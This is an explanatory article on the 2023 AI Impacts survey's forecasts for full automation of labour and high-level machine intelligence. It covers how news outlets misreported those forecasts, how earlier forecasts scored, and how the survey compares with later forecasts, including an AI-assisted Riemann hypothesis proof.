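| Allwork.Space (Catacora) | 2116 | Yes | From 2164 to 2116 |
| Mashable | None | No | 48 years |
| PYMNTS | 2047 | Yes | Not given |

### What the reports got wrong

The most common mistake was treating a forecast of what machines could do as a forecast of what would happen to jobs. Catacora's headline referred to AI that "Will Automate All Human Jobs", and The Decoder wrote of occupations "being fully automated", whereas the abstract describes them as becoming automatable. The difference matters because respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

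PYMNTS used adoption to explain the 69 years between 2047 and 2116, taking the difference as evidence of "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". This is a mistake, because both questions were about feasibility. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, when they write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Large language models drafted most of that report, and human researchers checked the facts but didn't correct the mistake.

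A separate forecast covers employment. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives figures from a March 2026 study in which Karger and colleagues asked economists what share of American adults will be working or looking for work. That share was 62.6% in 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 55.0% if AI progresses rapidly and 59.2% if it progresses slowly, a difference of only about four percentage points. Even with rapid progress, these economists don't expect paid work to end by 2050.

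PYMNTS also reported a probability as a date when it wrote that full automation "was not expected until 2116". The forecast gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116 and a 10% chance by 2037, within the careers of many people now at work.

All five outlets mentioned the 2,778 researchers in the survey, but none mentioned that the FAOL date came from 774 of them. Journalists aren't entirely to blame, because the abstract gives only the larger number. The smaller one is in the body of the paper and on AI Impacts' results page.

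Catacora mixed up the two milestones. He quoted the abstract correctly, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, but in the next paragraph he wrote that the forecast for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) had moved from 2164 to 2116. Those are the dates for full automation of labour (FAOL), while the HLMI forecast moved from 2060 to 2047. VentureBeat reported the dates correctly but wrote that FAOL would occur when "an occupation" becomes fully automatable, whereas the survey's definition covers every occupation.

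Catacora also treated the new forecast as a measurement of the technology, writing that the change "reveals just how fast" AI is advancing. By that reasoning, AI must have gone backwards between 2016 and 2022, when the FAOL date moved later. The survey recorded only researchers' opinions, though advances in AI may well have changed those opinions in 2023.

Mashable's writer was more careful, describing the acceleration as how things looked "from the point of view of experts in the field", but also wrote that the experts had "actually revised" their estimates, as if the same people had answered both surveys. Even if all 738 respondents to the 2022 survey had answered again in 2023, nearly three-quarters of that year's 2,778 respondents would have been new.

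### Answers from 2023 as news in 2025

PYMNTS reported that researchers had released the survey "this month". The release was the journal version of a paper that had been public since January 2024, and the answers dated from October 2023, two years earlier. The journal abstract opens with the October 2023 date, but PYMNTS left it out and kept the comparison with 2022. The HLMI date had moved 13 years in fourteen months, but a reader in late 2025 would naturally conclude that the shift had taken about three years and that researchers had just been asked.

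PYMNTS also called the survey the largest of AI experts to date. That was true in 2023, and the journal version still includes a similar claim. But in its FAQ, also from October 2025, AI Impacts mentions a survey published that year by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger, although only 4% of the people invited responded.

By then AI Impacts already had newer answers from a 2024 run of the survey. In July 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked forum users for more recent surveys, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". She promised them again in the October FAQ. In May 2026 the FAQ was still the latest post on the AI Impacts blog, and the results weren't there. 2116 therefore remains the group's most recent published date for full automation.

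### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody will be able to check the FAOL forecast properly for a long time, but the survey's forecasts for narrow tasks can be checked much sooner. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the narrow-task forecasts from the first survey. By his count, the experts had expected nine milestones to be met by early 2023, and ten were.

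He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. Levermore gives 0.21 in another copy of the analysis on AI Impacts' website, but draws the same conclusion. The experts' score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had made every waiting time one and a half times as long, and it would also have worsened if they had shortened the waits by the same factor.

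That is a decent record but not a spectacular one, since 0.19 isn't very far below what a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The essayist Alexander presents it more favourably in *Through a Glass Darkly*, writing that the only people who foresaw the AI revolution were the 352 experts in the survey. Levermore had to decide for himself whether some milestones had been reached, and he warns that his method is probably a little unfair to the experts. He also doubts that accuracy over a few years is strong evidence of accuracy over longer periods. That matters a great deal for full automation, because his check covers less than seven years, while the 2116 date is 93 years after the survey.

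In one of the longer forecasts from 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

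The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had found every step valid.

The headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) gives AI all the credit, but Alpöge said he found the proof "working with Claude", as quoted in Yates' *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the work, starting with an easier version of the setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion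 near the end.

The survey asked when AI would solve such a problem, not when it would help a mathematician to do so, so on a strict reading the Riemann proof doesn't settle the forecast. But it comes very close, and it came about 24 years before the 50% date. OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, in September 2026. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one.

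These results suggest that the respondents underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. They don't prove the respondents wrong, because a forecast with a 50% date of 2050 allows some chance of success by 2026. Respondents to the 2023 survey also put the 50% date for AI proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals 22 years away, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would surely qualify.

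This matters for full automation because many respondents had named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last that machines would be able to do. If they were too cautious about the hardest work in those fields, they may also have been too cautious about the jobs, and so about FAOL. But a mathematician's job involves more than proving theorems. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search, and the 17 million lines came without a paper explaining them to other mathematicians. Faster progress in mathematics is also not direct evidence about physical work, such as installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which respondents put 17 years away.

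### Forecasts made since 2023

The 2116 forecast was unusually late even when it was new. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues compare it with forecasts based on other people's judgement, and it is later than all of them. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and had dropped to 2031 by 2025. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power also had central estimates in the 2030s.

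None of these forecasts is a newer answer to AI Impacts' question, because the milestones differ. The difference is easy to see in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well at forecasting in the past. It asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

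- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In most ways this is an easier target than FAOL. It leaves out physical work and allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost more than a person. It is harder in that someone must be selling the system, while FAOL only requires that machines could be built.

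The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. These dates aren't directly comparable to AI Impacts' 50% years, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance lowers the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 to about 40%. On the same assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which would put the overall 50% year around 2057. This rough calculation from group medians gives a date about ten years later than AI Impacts' date for HLMI and nearly sixty years earlier than its date for FAOL.

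The panel may also have been too cautious about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open and more than seven months left in the year, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

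Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expect far faster progress. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), they all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

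| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | October 2023 | Machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, for non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
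| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, for non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The forecast about AI researchers is the easiest to compare with the 2023 survey, which asked about the same occupation. The survey's respondents expected that job to take more than 27 years to become automatable, even after their forecast had fallen by about 25 years since 2022. Lifland and colleagues now expect something very similar to happen about four years after the survey.

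Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. This is more direct evidence than the survey's respondents had in 2023, but it concerns a single company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update in a hurry and say it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. The speed-up also surprised them. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

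Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although many researchers want it slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic.
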